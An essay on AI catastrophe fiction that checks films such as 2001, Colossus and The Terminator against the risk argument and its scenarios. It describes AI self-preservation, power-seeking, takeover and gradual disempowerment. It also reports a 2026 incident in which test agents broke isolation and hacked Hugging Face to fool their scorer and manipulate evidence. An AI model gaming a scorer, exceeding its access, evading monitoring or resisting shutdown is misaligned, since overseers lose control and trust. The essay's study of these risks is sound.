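# Conveying AI catastrophe through fiction, and the difficulty of depicting an unfriendly superintelligence

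## What a story of AI catastrophe has to convey

AI catastrophe fiction is a loose name for the films, novels, short stories and dated scenarios in which artificial intelligence brings disaster on humanity. Most of it exists to entertain. A smaller part comes from people who think that advanced AI could in fact end in catastrophe, and who use stories to explain how. The same people have long complained that the famous stories get the explanation wrong. To follow the complaint, one needs the argument that they want a story to carry. It comes down to four claims:

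1. People may build AI systems far more capable than humans.
2. Those systems may pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
3. A wide range of goals would give such a system reason to gain power and resist shutdown.
4. A sufficiently capable system might succeed.

### The argument, claim by claim

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An example would be a single program that does better physics than the best physicists and negotiates better than the best diplomats. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a very similar definition. His definition excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which was smart in only one narrow domain. It also excludes the scientific community, which manages feats that no single person could, because the community is not one intellect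 and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it. Many film robots don't qualify either, because they exceed humans in strength and durability rather than intelligence.

The usual account of how a superintelligence might appear quickly is the intelligence explosion, in which AI capability rises rapidly as AI systems improve their successors. For example, one model writes better training software for the next, which writes better software still. The mathematician I. J. Good (1966) supplied the reasoning in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity can design a better machine, which can do the same. Good welcomed the prospect, and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Decades later, Eliezer Yudkowsky,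 Salamon and colleagues took the same reasoning as grounds for worry in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Their employer, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, exists to reduce that risk. Bostrom thought the move from roughly human level to far beyond it might take days, but a system that took twenty years would raise the same question about its goals.

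Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended, as when a hospital installs a system to raise patient satisfaction and the system learns to discard negative questionnaires. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis, and it answers the common objection that a truly intelligent machine would see that such behavior was foolish or wrong. He used "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. To illustrate, he borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he can still plan superbly. Bostrom could therefore leave open whether moral facts exist,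 since a mind might plan superbly and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them or act on them.

He also thought, in 2012, that a goal like computing the digits of pi would probably be easier to build in than human values. He had in mind programmers who set a goal directly. Developers now shape a model's dispositions largely by training it on human text and human feedback, so it is unclear how much of his remark still applies. The thesis itself is only that the bad combinations are possible.

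An unfriendly superintelligence is one whose pursuit of its goals would be disastrous for humans, whether or not it bears them ill will. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom introduced in a 2003 paper. In his example, well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in a goal system and create a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns the Earth into paperclip factories, then a growing share of space, and resists any attempt to change its goal.

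No one in this story hates anyone. Yudkowsky (2008) gave the point its best-known wording, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", and added that it has other uses for your atoms. This matters to a storyteller because a machine that hates people has to care about them, so the hero can apologise to it, move it to pity or earn its respect at the end. People have leverage over the paperclip maximiser only while they are useful to it. According to Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, nearly all scholars with a careful account of the subject reject the idea of a robot uprising and think the danger lies in indifference.

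Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals, including making paperclips, would seek the same means, such as resources, self-preservation and freedom from interference. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) made the case with a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers take special precautions, the robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would resist being turned off even without a fear of death, because it can't win games while it is off.

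Bostrom, who called Omohundro's papers on the subject pioneering, drew up his own list in 2012: self-preservation, protection of the agent's own goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An agent would protect its goals because it judges any proposed change by the goals it has now. A paperclip maximiser would resist being turned into a stamp collector because it would expect fewer paperclips as a result. A modest goal doesn't necessarily stop an agent from acquiring resources. In a footnote, Bostrom considered an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it would keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as doing so had no significant drawback for it. Good conduct is also weak evidence that a system is safe. A system that computes pi would cooperate with people while cooperation yielded the most digits, but once it expected more digits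 without them, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". Bostrom acknowledged that an agent among rivals of similar strength may not find expansion worthwhile, and that nobody fully understands how such rivalries would go.

The remaining question is whether the machine would win. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over the world against human wishes, for example by quietly acquiring control of every army and bank. In 2003 Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence could well have no rival, and that even one on an isolated computer, with only a text connection to the world, might persuade its keepers to let it out. His evidence that it could escape was thin, and he called it preliminary. This part of the argument involves the most guesswork, because nobody knows how much power a given lead in intelligence would provide. Bostrom still recommended building a superintelligence,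 with great care, as soon as possible, partly because it could help against other dangers such as war with advanced nanotechnology.

### What "realistic" means

For the purpose of judging this genre, a story is realistic when its causes match the ones researchers argue about, regardless of how likely it is. A story in which a logistics program starves a city because someone gave it a careless target may be realistic but very improbable. A film that ends in human extinction, which some researchers take seriously as a forecast, is still unrealistic if its machine rebels out of wounded pride. Mistaking realism for likelihood, or likelihood for realism, does harm. Eden complained that sceptics often attack a film's plot, and that some have even attributed it to researchers who had taken pains to disown it.

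Some critics think no story of this kind can be realistic, because they reject the argument itself. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", speculative calculations of tipping points, and a tendency to treat AI as a rival person. Few of the papers dealt with infrastructure, politics or the position of the large technology companies. The three argue that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, only judge them more or less plausible, and that the attention these futures attract hampers regulation of the harms AI already causes. On this view, a film that followed Bostrom faithfully might well be worse than *The Terminator*, because audiences could believe it.

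Some of this criticism is fair. One paper in the sample has AI developing motivations as it becomes aware of its own mortality, which resembles a film plot. But Omohundro's chess robot doesn't need to be aware of anything, so this criticism applies only to bad versions of the argument. The complaint about growth models and speculative calculations is harder to dismiss, because it bears on whether superintelligence will arrive at all and whether it could win. The sample is also limited, since Bareis and colleagues searched two journal databases in September 2024, and they note that much of this debate takes place in books, blogs and commentaries. A critic who thinks the whole argument is mistaken can still apply the definition, just as an unbeliever can judge whether a painter depicted the Annunciation correctly.

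### Why tell it as a story

No superintelligence has ever existed, so people warning about the danger of one have no past disaster to point to, whereas campaigners against nuclear weapons can point to Hiroshima.

Some people also find the bare argument unclear or unmoving. When Yudkowsky listed its claims and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of them he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first claim too "jargony" to know whether he agreed. In a forum post, *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?*, a lay reader compared logical arguments about superintelligence to household gas without the smell that suppliers add so people will notice a leak. The poster wanted something as reliably frightening as a lion running at you. One reply recommended Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message", but the poster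 had already watched an animated version and forgotten it. These anecdotes show why people keep asking for a story, but experiments on persuasion are a better guide to what stories do.

Most audiences already know some stories about AI. In a 2016 CBS News survey that named several AI films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*, only 19% of respondents had seen none of them. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey that asked an online sample of 10,005 people in eight countries where they had heard about AI. Films or TV shows came third, at 40%, just behind social media (45%) and television reports (42%). Only 13% mentioned their own use of products with AI in them. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and direct experience has surely risen since. The 2019 survey also recorded where people remembered hearing about AI, which doesn't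 show that films formed their opinions.

A British survey from the late 2010s examined the impressions that stories about AI had left on the public. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal had reviewed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each with a corresponding fear. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal then asked 1,078 people about all eight, weighting the sample to represent the UK population.

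| Hope or fear | What AI might do | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease (hope) | Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | Replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Dominance (hope) | Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
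| Uprising (fear) | Let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Gratification (hope) | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation (fear) | Please people so well that they prefer it to humans | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Immortality (hope) | Transform medicine so that people live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

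Ease and immortality were the only two items on the survey's list that excited more people than they worried. Even the perfect friend made respondents uneasy. Uprising is the item closest to the catastrophe argument, and nearly twice as many people thought it likely as unlikely (30% against 16%). But the survey described it as "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which doesn't mention goals. Someone who agreed might have pictured a vengeful android or a paperclip maximiser, and we can't tell which from the survey.

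Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots. Only 14 brought up fiction, and every title they named was a film or a TV series, with six mentions of *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two of *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues rightly drew no conclusions from so few people. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) identified a wider weakness in later research on public attitudes, which typically treats AI as a single entity. A respondent who is calm about AI in medical scans but alarmed by autonomous weapons has no good way to answer a question about "AI".

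### Four forms

Writers have used four rather different forms to tell these stories, and it is unfair to hold one of them to another's standard.

Commercial film and fiction reach by far the most people, but they are an unreliable guide to the future of AI. Shahar Avin (2024) gave several reasons in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey of ways to think about where AI might lead. Writers have to entertain to make a living, and what entertains need not inform. Visual media in particular push writers to give the AI a body, usually a robot's, which draws attention away from software and networks. The most popular works crowd out other perspectives. Audiences and critics seldom penalise a film for misleading people about the future, because they don't go to it for an accurate forecast.

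A parable is a short invented case that isolates one point and doesn't claim to depict the future. The paperclip maximiser is one. Readers who object that no company would build one have mistaken the parable for a prediction, and its author may be partly to blame if the setting looked too much like a real factory.

Fiction writers who work on AI or its dangers try to depict the causes of a catastrophe accurately. They usually have a smaller audience than a film studio, and their readers will tell them about errors.

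A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of the future, offered as a best guess rather than as entertainment. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which appeared in 2025. Unlike a film, a scenario forecast can be checked against events as its dates arrive. Avin writes that specialists on the future of AI research carefully and argue well, but that their predictions still tend to fare poorly because of bias, partial perspectives and nonlinear trends.

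## Checking screen AIs against the risk argument

People who disagree about whether a film gets AI right are often talking about different parts of it. One has the killer robots in mind and the other has the computer that sent them. Five questions separate the parts:

1. Where does the AI's goal come from? In the risk argument, people build or train a system and end up with a goal other than the one they meant.
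2. Why does it come into conflict with humans? They should be in its way, useful to it as material, or able to switch it off. A grudge is a bad sign.
3. What powers does it have, and how did it get them? Either someone handed them over, or the AI took them by means that the story can show.
4. How do companies and governments behave? Somebody paid for the system and connected it to things.
5. Could humans really win? If the AI is far more capable than they are, a close fight needs an explanation.

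The answers differ considerably across six cases. *The Terminator* here means the first three films in the series, and *Mission: Impossible* means the two films whose villain is an AI called the Entity.

| Film | Source of the goal | Reason for conflict | Powers | Companies and governments | Could humans win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) | Officials assign a space mission and a secret to keep | The crew consider disconnecting the computer, HAL, which puts the mission first | HAL runs the ship because that is its job | Officials hide the mission's purpose from the astronauts who are awake | Yes, one astronaut disconnects it |
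| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | The US government tells it to prevent war | People who can start wars threaten the peace | The US gives it the nuclear arsenal, and it joins up with a Soviet twin | Both superpowers build one in secret and give up the controls | No |
| *The Terminator* (1984, 1991, 2003) | The US military builds it for defence, and nobody says what it finally wants | It classes all people as a threat, or its operators try to shut it down | The US gives it the nuclear arsenal, and it later builds robots and a time machine | The military automates its defences because the machines perform well | They lose the nuclear war and win the long war after it |
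| *The Matrix* (1999) | Nobody explains it | The human rebels don't know who started the war, but the machines now use people for energy, and one program loathes them | The machines won a war long ago and built a simulated world | Almost absent | A chosen hero can |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | A technology boss builds a robot, Ava, and tests whether she can escape | He plans to replace her, and she wants to leave | Charm, and a helper who can open the doors | One rich man works in secret with no oversight | No, she gets out |
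| *Mission: Impossible* (2023, 2025) | A US cyber-weapon outgrows its instructions | It wants control, and later human extinction | It enters networks everywhere, fakes what people see and hear, and takes over nuclear arsenals | Each government would rather own it than destroy it | Yes, one agent and his team trap it |

*Colossus* fits the risk argument best. The United States gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain so that nobody can tamper with it. Throughout the film, Colossus pursues its one goal of preventing war. It discovers its Soviet counterpart, demands a link, and fires missiles when the two governments cut the connection. By the end it rules the world, because people who aren't in charge can't start wars. Its makers get the peace they asked for but lose their freedom, which they never thought to ask it to protect. The film departs from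 the argument only near the end, when Colossus predicts that people will learn to love it. A system that cares only about preventing war has no use for love, unless it hopes the remark will calm people down.

HAL has the best reason for conflict. It reports a fault in the ship's antenna that the astronauts can't find. After two of them discuss disconnecting HAL, it kills four of the five people aboard and tells the survivor that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. Omohundro's chess robot would resist shutdown for the same reason. The film is vaguer about what first went wrong, but Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name explains that HAL's orders to keep a secret clashed with its duty to report accurately.

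*Ex Machina* is the only one of the six in which the AI wins mainly by being likeable. Ava persuades a visiting programmer that she cares for him, gets him to unlock the building, and leaves him trapped in it. The plot illustrates Bostrom's warning that good conduct is weak evidence of safety. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, counts Ava among the screen AIs with restricted or ambiguous aims, and the escape of one robot is not an AI takeover. Her maker is less believable than she is, since he seems to have done alone what takes a real company thousands of employees.

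The *Mission: Impossible* films depict governments more realistically than they depict the Entity, their AI villain. Every government knows that the Entity is dangerous, but wants to control it. In the second film about the Entity, advisers press the American president to strike the other nuclear powers before it can seize their missiles. The Entity's own behavior is less convincing. It first gathers power, which would help it achieve almost any goal, but then plans a nuclear holocaust that it will sit out in a bunker. The films never make clear what it would gain from this.

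*The Matrix* does worst, although its machines have more of a motive than people remember. The human rebels don't know who started the war with the machines, but they know that humans blackened the sky to cut off the machines' solar power. The machines now farm human bodies for electricity instead. Eden called this highly unlikely and remarked that people cost a lot more to farm than potatoes.

### What the departures are for

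Scriptwriters who depart from the risk argument usually do so to meet a need, and anyone who wants to write a more accurate story will have to meet that need another way.

In *Terminator 2*, the military computer Skynet suddenly becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on 29 August 1997. Giving the exact minute lets the film turn a piece of equipment into a character in one line of dialogue. A realistic version might show months of training with no visible change, which few filmmakers would want to film. But the sudden awakening may lead viewers to conclude that a machine is safe until it becomes conscious, and the risk argument doesn't depend on consciousness. *2001* avoids this problem by leaving the question open. An interviewer asks whether HAL has feelings, an astronaut replies that nobody can truthfully answer, and the plot works either way.

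A villain that hates humanity has something to say. In the best-known speech in *The Matrix*, the program Agent Smith tells his captive, Morpheus, that humanity is a plague. It is a good scene, but an indifferent machine wouldn't give that speech, because it would have no interest in the captive's opinion. HAL shows no hatred and is frightening because he stays polite.

Humanoid bodies let actors play machines and let heroes fight them hand to hand. In *Domination*, the lawyer and writer Matthew Butterick argues that such bodies make no economic sense, since an AI at war would have simpler and cheaper methods than building mechanical soldiers. He calls this mistake the Skynet fallacy. Fans of the Terminator films reply that Skynet also has aircraft and tanks, and uses the humanoid models to hunt survivors in places with doors, stairs and cellars. This reasonably explains why Skynet would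 build some androids, but not why a far more capable mind would still have trouble finding people hiding in cellars.

A single off switch gives the heroes a target for the last act. HAL has a room full of memory modules, Skynet has a company laboratory that the heroes of *Terminator 2* can blow up, and the Entity has its original code in a sunken submarine. Software isn't usually confined to one place. *Terminator 3* reflects this by making Skynet a program spread over millions of ordinary computers, with no core to attack. At the end of their quest, the heroes find only an old fallout shelter. Of all the endings in the series, this one is closest to the risk argument.

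The last rule is that the hero wins. Bostrom once asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without successors. He thought this might be much more probable than a victory over robot warriors, but wouldn't be much fun to watch. The rule makes some commercial sense. *Colossus*, in which the humans lose, took in about $309,000 on a budget of $2 million. But *Ex Machina* also ends badly for its humans, and it earned more than twice what it cost.

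### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

A writer could correct all five departures and still not satisfy Yudkowsky. In a 2007 essay, he reported that more than half the time when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first response was a comparison with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He called this the fallacy of "generalizing from fictional evidence".

Part of his argument is that storytellers choose events because they make a good story, so the events are a poor sample of what might happen. But he thought that even an author with no taste for drama would mislead, because a story has to follow one path, whereas an analyst can say "I don't know" and assign probabilities to several. He illustrated this with a parody in which a hero boards an alien ship, holding a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%.

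Yudkowsky also makes a more technical argument, that most of the work in answering a hard question lies in narrowing down the possibilities. He uses the example of whether AIs will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, and supposes that establishing this would take about 100 bits of evidence. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so the first 98 would narrow them by a factor of about 3 × 10²⁹. (The numbers are only illustrative.) Nobody has those 98 bits, but because the film suggested capsules, people discuss the idea as if only the last two bits were in question.

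People who start from *The Matrix* also picture armies and ask who will win and who should, rather than how many kinds of mind an AI could have or how much depends on the way people build the first one. Yudkowsky noticed that people treat such plots less as prophecies than as historical cases. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films, but people do ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as if it had happened. Yudkowsky had made the same mistake. When someone cited a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't increase intelligence much, he objected that the character in question had lost most of his hardware, before realising that none of it had ever existed.

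Yudkowsky's account of the bad inference is hard to fault, but it is less convincing as a reason to keep films out of the conversation. His evidence that they distort people's judgement came mostly from his own conversations, and someone who uses HAL to explain what resistance to shutdown would look like isn't offering HAL as proof that it will occur. He conceded in the comments that people who read no science fiction are often worse off, because they imagine the future as the present in silver jumpsuits. AISafety.info treats such stories as illustrations rather than arguments. This avoids the bad inference, but audiences still picture the robot armies, which is where the dispute over *The Terminator* begins.

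### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

In March 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper discussed AI risk on the podcast *The Weeds*. The host, Matthew Yglesias, played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked whether that was for real. Piper said that AI risk didn't look much like *The Terminator*, and ridiculed the idea of robots that develop "a deep loathing for humanity". A year later, *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (skluug, 2022) disputed this. The writer claimed no relevant expertise but had evidently consulted the script. The rebuttal also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI catastrophe write.

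The post reduces the worry to two steps: people may create AI more powerful than themselves, and that AI may not share their goals. Both steps are in the films, and skluug thinks they summarize the case adequately even without instrumental convergence. The post also argues that the films do contain instrumental convergence. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side". In the second, Skynet's operators see how fast it is learning and "in a panic, they try to pull the plug", so it fights back. Neither speech mentions hatred, and skluug suspects that critics are thinking of *The Matrix*.

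The point about hatred is correct, which means Eden was also wrong to call Skynet malevolent. The claim about instrumental convergence is weaker. Nobody in these speeches explains what Skynet wants to stay switched on for, and without a further goal, a viewer can't tell whether it wants to survive as a means to an end or just by instinct.

A month later, Yglesias (2022) took up the post in *The case for Terminator analogies*, an essay for his newsletter Slow Boring. He reads the first film as a case of misalignment, in which the military tells a computer to eliminate threats and the computer counts everyone as a threat. He also added the arms race argument, which people sometimes credit to skluug. In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor tries to prevent the catastrophe by destroying the research that leads to Skynet, but in *Terminator 3* it turns out that she only delayed it. Yglesias thinks this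 is how things would go, because the American, Russian and Chinese militaries are all afraid of falling behind, and if one country banned the research, another would continue it.

He is probably right about the militaries, but he had to add some of this himself because it isn't in the films. In the third film, officials switch Skynet on because a computer virus has crippled their networks, without pressure from a foreign rival. The first two films have the Cold War in the background and a contractor selling computers to the Pentagon. *Colossus*, with its two secret machines, and the *Mission: Impossible* films show rivalry between governments far more directly.

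skluug conceded that the time travel is absurd and that Skynet never does anything very clever. If it did, the humans wouldn't stand a chance and there would be no film. On this view the honest correction is that AI risk is "worse than Terminator". The post also points out that some specialists do expect something rather like a machine revolt. Journalists had presented the work of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as a less cinematic alternative, but Christiano himself wrote that one of his two scenarios "really is more like Terminator" and that it includes AI control of the military. As for strategy, the post cites the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, which came out around the time that asteroid tracking won political support. Those films followed a real comet strike on Jupiter, though, so it is hard to know how much credit they deserve.

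The best replies on the forum criticised parts of the film other than Skynet's motives. One commenter complained that the films spend three hours undermining the message for every ten minutes of lip service to it, because nearly all of the running time shows humans beating robots in physical fights. Others said viewers come to think that the danger lies in androids and that people could avoid it by not building any. Another pointed out that machine-learning engineers and policy staff have to decide quickly whether an idea deserves their attention, and that many were already sceptical. To them, a Hollywood comparison may suggest that the speaker got the worry from a film. But a commenter who had often explained AI risk said that most listeners easily set aside the time travel and the androids, and that the comparison made the danger feel real rather than like a thought experiment. The same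 person had repeated many of the standard complaints about Skynet before watching *Terminator 2*, and was embarrassed to find that Skynet wasn't so far from the real concern.

In a follow-up, skluug partly retreated from the first post's claim that it was "fundamentally dishonest" to deny the resemblance. Skluug now thought this too idealistic, because likeness is a matter of judgement and a busy listener won't stay for the full explanation. The follow-up also clarified that the argument covered only existential risk from misaligned AI, not harms such as biased algorithms. The argument was originally aimed at Piper's preferred comparison, the cigarette company Philip Morris, which skluug thought gave listeners nothing to picture.

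The two sides now agree about almost everything in the films, but they disagree about what a listener pictures on hearing "yes, like *The Terminator*" and about which listeners matter. The comparison does harm if listeners picture a metal skeleton treading on skulls, but it explains much of the risk if they picture a defence computer that nobody can switch off. An engineer and a voter may well differ on this. The participants relied on experience and intuition to answer these questions. One proposed focus groups, but another doubted that they would help with such a well-informed audience. For now, Yglesias has the most usable advice. He suggests accepting the comparison and saying at once that it applies to Skynet's decision to start a nuclear war, which happens mostly offscreen, and not to the android with the shotgun.

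### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

All of this happened before there was a large real incident to compare with the films. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out digital tasks with little supervision, on cybersecurity problems. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found ways to communicate, and roughly 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

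The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's first explanation, that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to the test, which would have suited a heist film. OpenAI then invited outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, published in August, gave a stranger motive. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* of having expected theft too. But the agents already had a way to get the answers. They believed that the automated scorer would reject answers they hadn't reached in the intended way, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face wanted information about the scorer so that they could fool it.

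This is the investigators' best reading, and they acknowledged its weakness. They had far too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they saw no specific case of it lying to them but added that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred".

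If this reading is right, the incident fits the risk argument on the first two questions. The goal came from people, who wanted agents that would solve problems but got agents that tried to satisfy a scorer. The agents used Hugging Face only as a place to look for information, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that any of them bore it ill will. No AI in the six film cases has a goal as trivial as a good score. Ava comes closest because she is also being tested, but passing her test means escaping.

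The agents also showed less concern for self-preservation than screen AIs such as Skynet. Their joint projects sometimes needed one agent to risk failing its own task so that the others could learn something, and Cotra reports that several volunteers ended their runs early. A scriptwriter using the incident would have to leave out the scene in which the machine pleads for its life. Omohundro's argument allows for this behavior. His chess robot resists shutdown only because nobody else will win its games, so an agent with hundreds of peers working toward the same end has less reason to resist.

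OpenAI admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It is less clear how far the agents tried to deceive people. OpenAI found "little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers", according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*, while the outside investigators found that one in five of the agents they examined showed a clear interest in manipulating evidence. Both findings can be true if the agents were trying to deceive the scorer rather than human reviewers. But Cotra notes that the techniques the agents were researching would have altered the same records a human might read.

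Zvi Mowshowitz, who has followed AI closely for years, wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) that the hack would have been "dismissed as too on the nose" as a story. The humans would have seemed "too blind and stupid" and the AIs too idealised. He had long expected trouble of this kind, so he isn't a neutral judge of how well the event fits the predictions. His remark about the humans is still useful to writers, because readers tend to blame the author when characters miss obvious warnings.

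The humans won this time. Cotra still felt that the incident was more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She imagined agents that first gain a hidden foothold inside an AI company, then corrupt its monitoring and its newer models, and only much later try to take control of governments and armies. Readers of her post objected that most ways of seizing power wouldn't be available within six months. Her prediction for that period was only that the best agents would probably be able to establish the foothold.

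## Telling a catastrophe that has no rebelling machine

The agents that Cotra imagined would still have to seize power at some point. In scenarios of gradual disempowerment, people lose influence without a revolt, by handing control to AI in many small steps and then being unable to take it back. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, treats this kind of loss as distinct because no single agent causes it and no single event defines it, though most scriptwriters would want at least one of those.

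### Christiano's two scenarios

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) doubted the usual picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers. He told two other stories, only one of which lacks a revolt.

Christiano's scenario is about measurement. Machine learning works by trial and error, which needs a score. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but nobody can find out in the same way whether electing Alice would bring about the kind of society Bob wants. Christiano thinks AI will widen the gap between our ability to pursue goals we can measure and our ability to pursue those we can't. Suppose officials want fewer complaints about crime and a public that feels safe. A capable system may achieve both by hiding police failures and discouraging complaints. For a while, people notice such tricks and correct the target. Eventually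 this becomes too complicated for them, so they automate the corrections, using another measurable target. The same happens in companies and legislatures. Some states slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, people really are getting richer, so informed observers can't agree on whether anything is wrong, and there may be no single point at which everyone recognises the problem.

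In the story about influence, some of the systems seek power. Training tries out a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would also score well, because systems that score well get used. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he thought they would be hard to remove, since selecting systems that seem nice rewards the appearance of niceness. At first these systems make themselves useful, though a few fail visibly, as when an automated company takes the money and runs. If people catch the small failures quickly, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off so many failures at once that humans can't recover.

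Christiano adds a bloodless version, in which military leaders issue an order and find that it has no effect. Both versions have a decisive scene, and a writer who retells this scenario as a gentle decline omits the military's part in it.

### Companies that no longer need people

Andrew Critch describes an AI catastrophe without a villain in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which begins with the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Critch calls a process "agent-agnostic" if it tends to reach the same end whoever carries out the steps.

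His main example begins with management software that works so well that managers can leave nearly everything to it, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated firms in mining, construction and utilities start trading mainly with one another, because they close deals faster. Within a few years they have replaced their human workers, with generous severance pay. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, so regulators have little basis for stepping in, because competition law is based on harm to consumers. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the firms are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people are sure, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

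Critch then retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever automates next. An author can test a draft by swapping two characters' roles. If the outcome doesn't change, the story is about the pressure on them, and the author should check that readers can see that pressure.

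The step from cheap goods to missing oxygen is the weakest in Critch's story. Competition explains why people lose their jobs, but the companies' owners need oxygen too, and software that reliably acted in their interests would take this into account. Critch fills the gap by giving the firms opaque objectives that came from training that rewarded productive business practices. So his story needs misalignment as well as competition. He could reply that factory owners have always needed clean air, and their factories polluted it anyway.

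### Why institutions serve people at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) tries to describe a catastrophe without misaligned software, in which every AI system may do just what its user asks. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and shop, but mostly because those institutions can't run without people. Nobody notices the second reason because it has always been true.

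In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labor. Businesses therefore cater to people, who have money because businesses need their work. If AI does the work, businesses stop paying workers and cater to whoever has the money instead. Wages might well rise in the early years before they collapse.

Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas used to need people to believe and spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems can write, spread and select ideas for one another, a thoroughly anti-human ideology could survive without human believers.

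States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, which gives even dictators a reason for restraint. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to one funded by oil revenue, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes.

Using one institution to restrain another can still leave people with less influence. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people who used to fund the government now depend on it, and they lose the influence that funding it gave them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two endings. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable but no longer decide anything important. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

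### No villain and no last act

These accounts leave the audience with nobody to blame. The manager who automates keeps her company in business, and if she refuses, a rival will automate instead. There is also no single moment when a viewer would want to warn the characters. A forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* describes a "shell game" in which each specialist expects somebody else's field to solve the problem. This would make a good comic scene, with an economist counting on the government and a minister counting on the economy, but it wouldn't work as the ending of a film.

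A network of trading companies is hard to film because it has no body to put on screen. It is also complicated, and Avin counted complexity among the things that make a story less entertaining. Films tend to fall back on a rebelling machine, as *WALL-E* (2008) does. Its humans have grown helpless aboard a ship where machines do everything, which is close to gradual disempowerment. But for the climax, the ship's autopilot defies the captain, who wins by switching it to manual.

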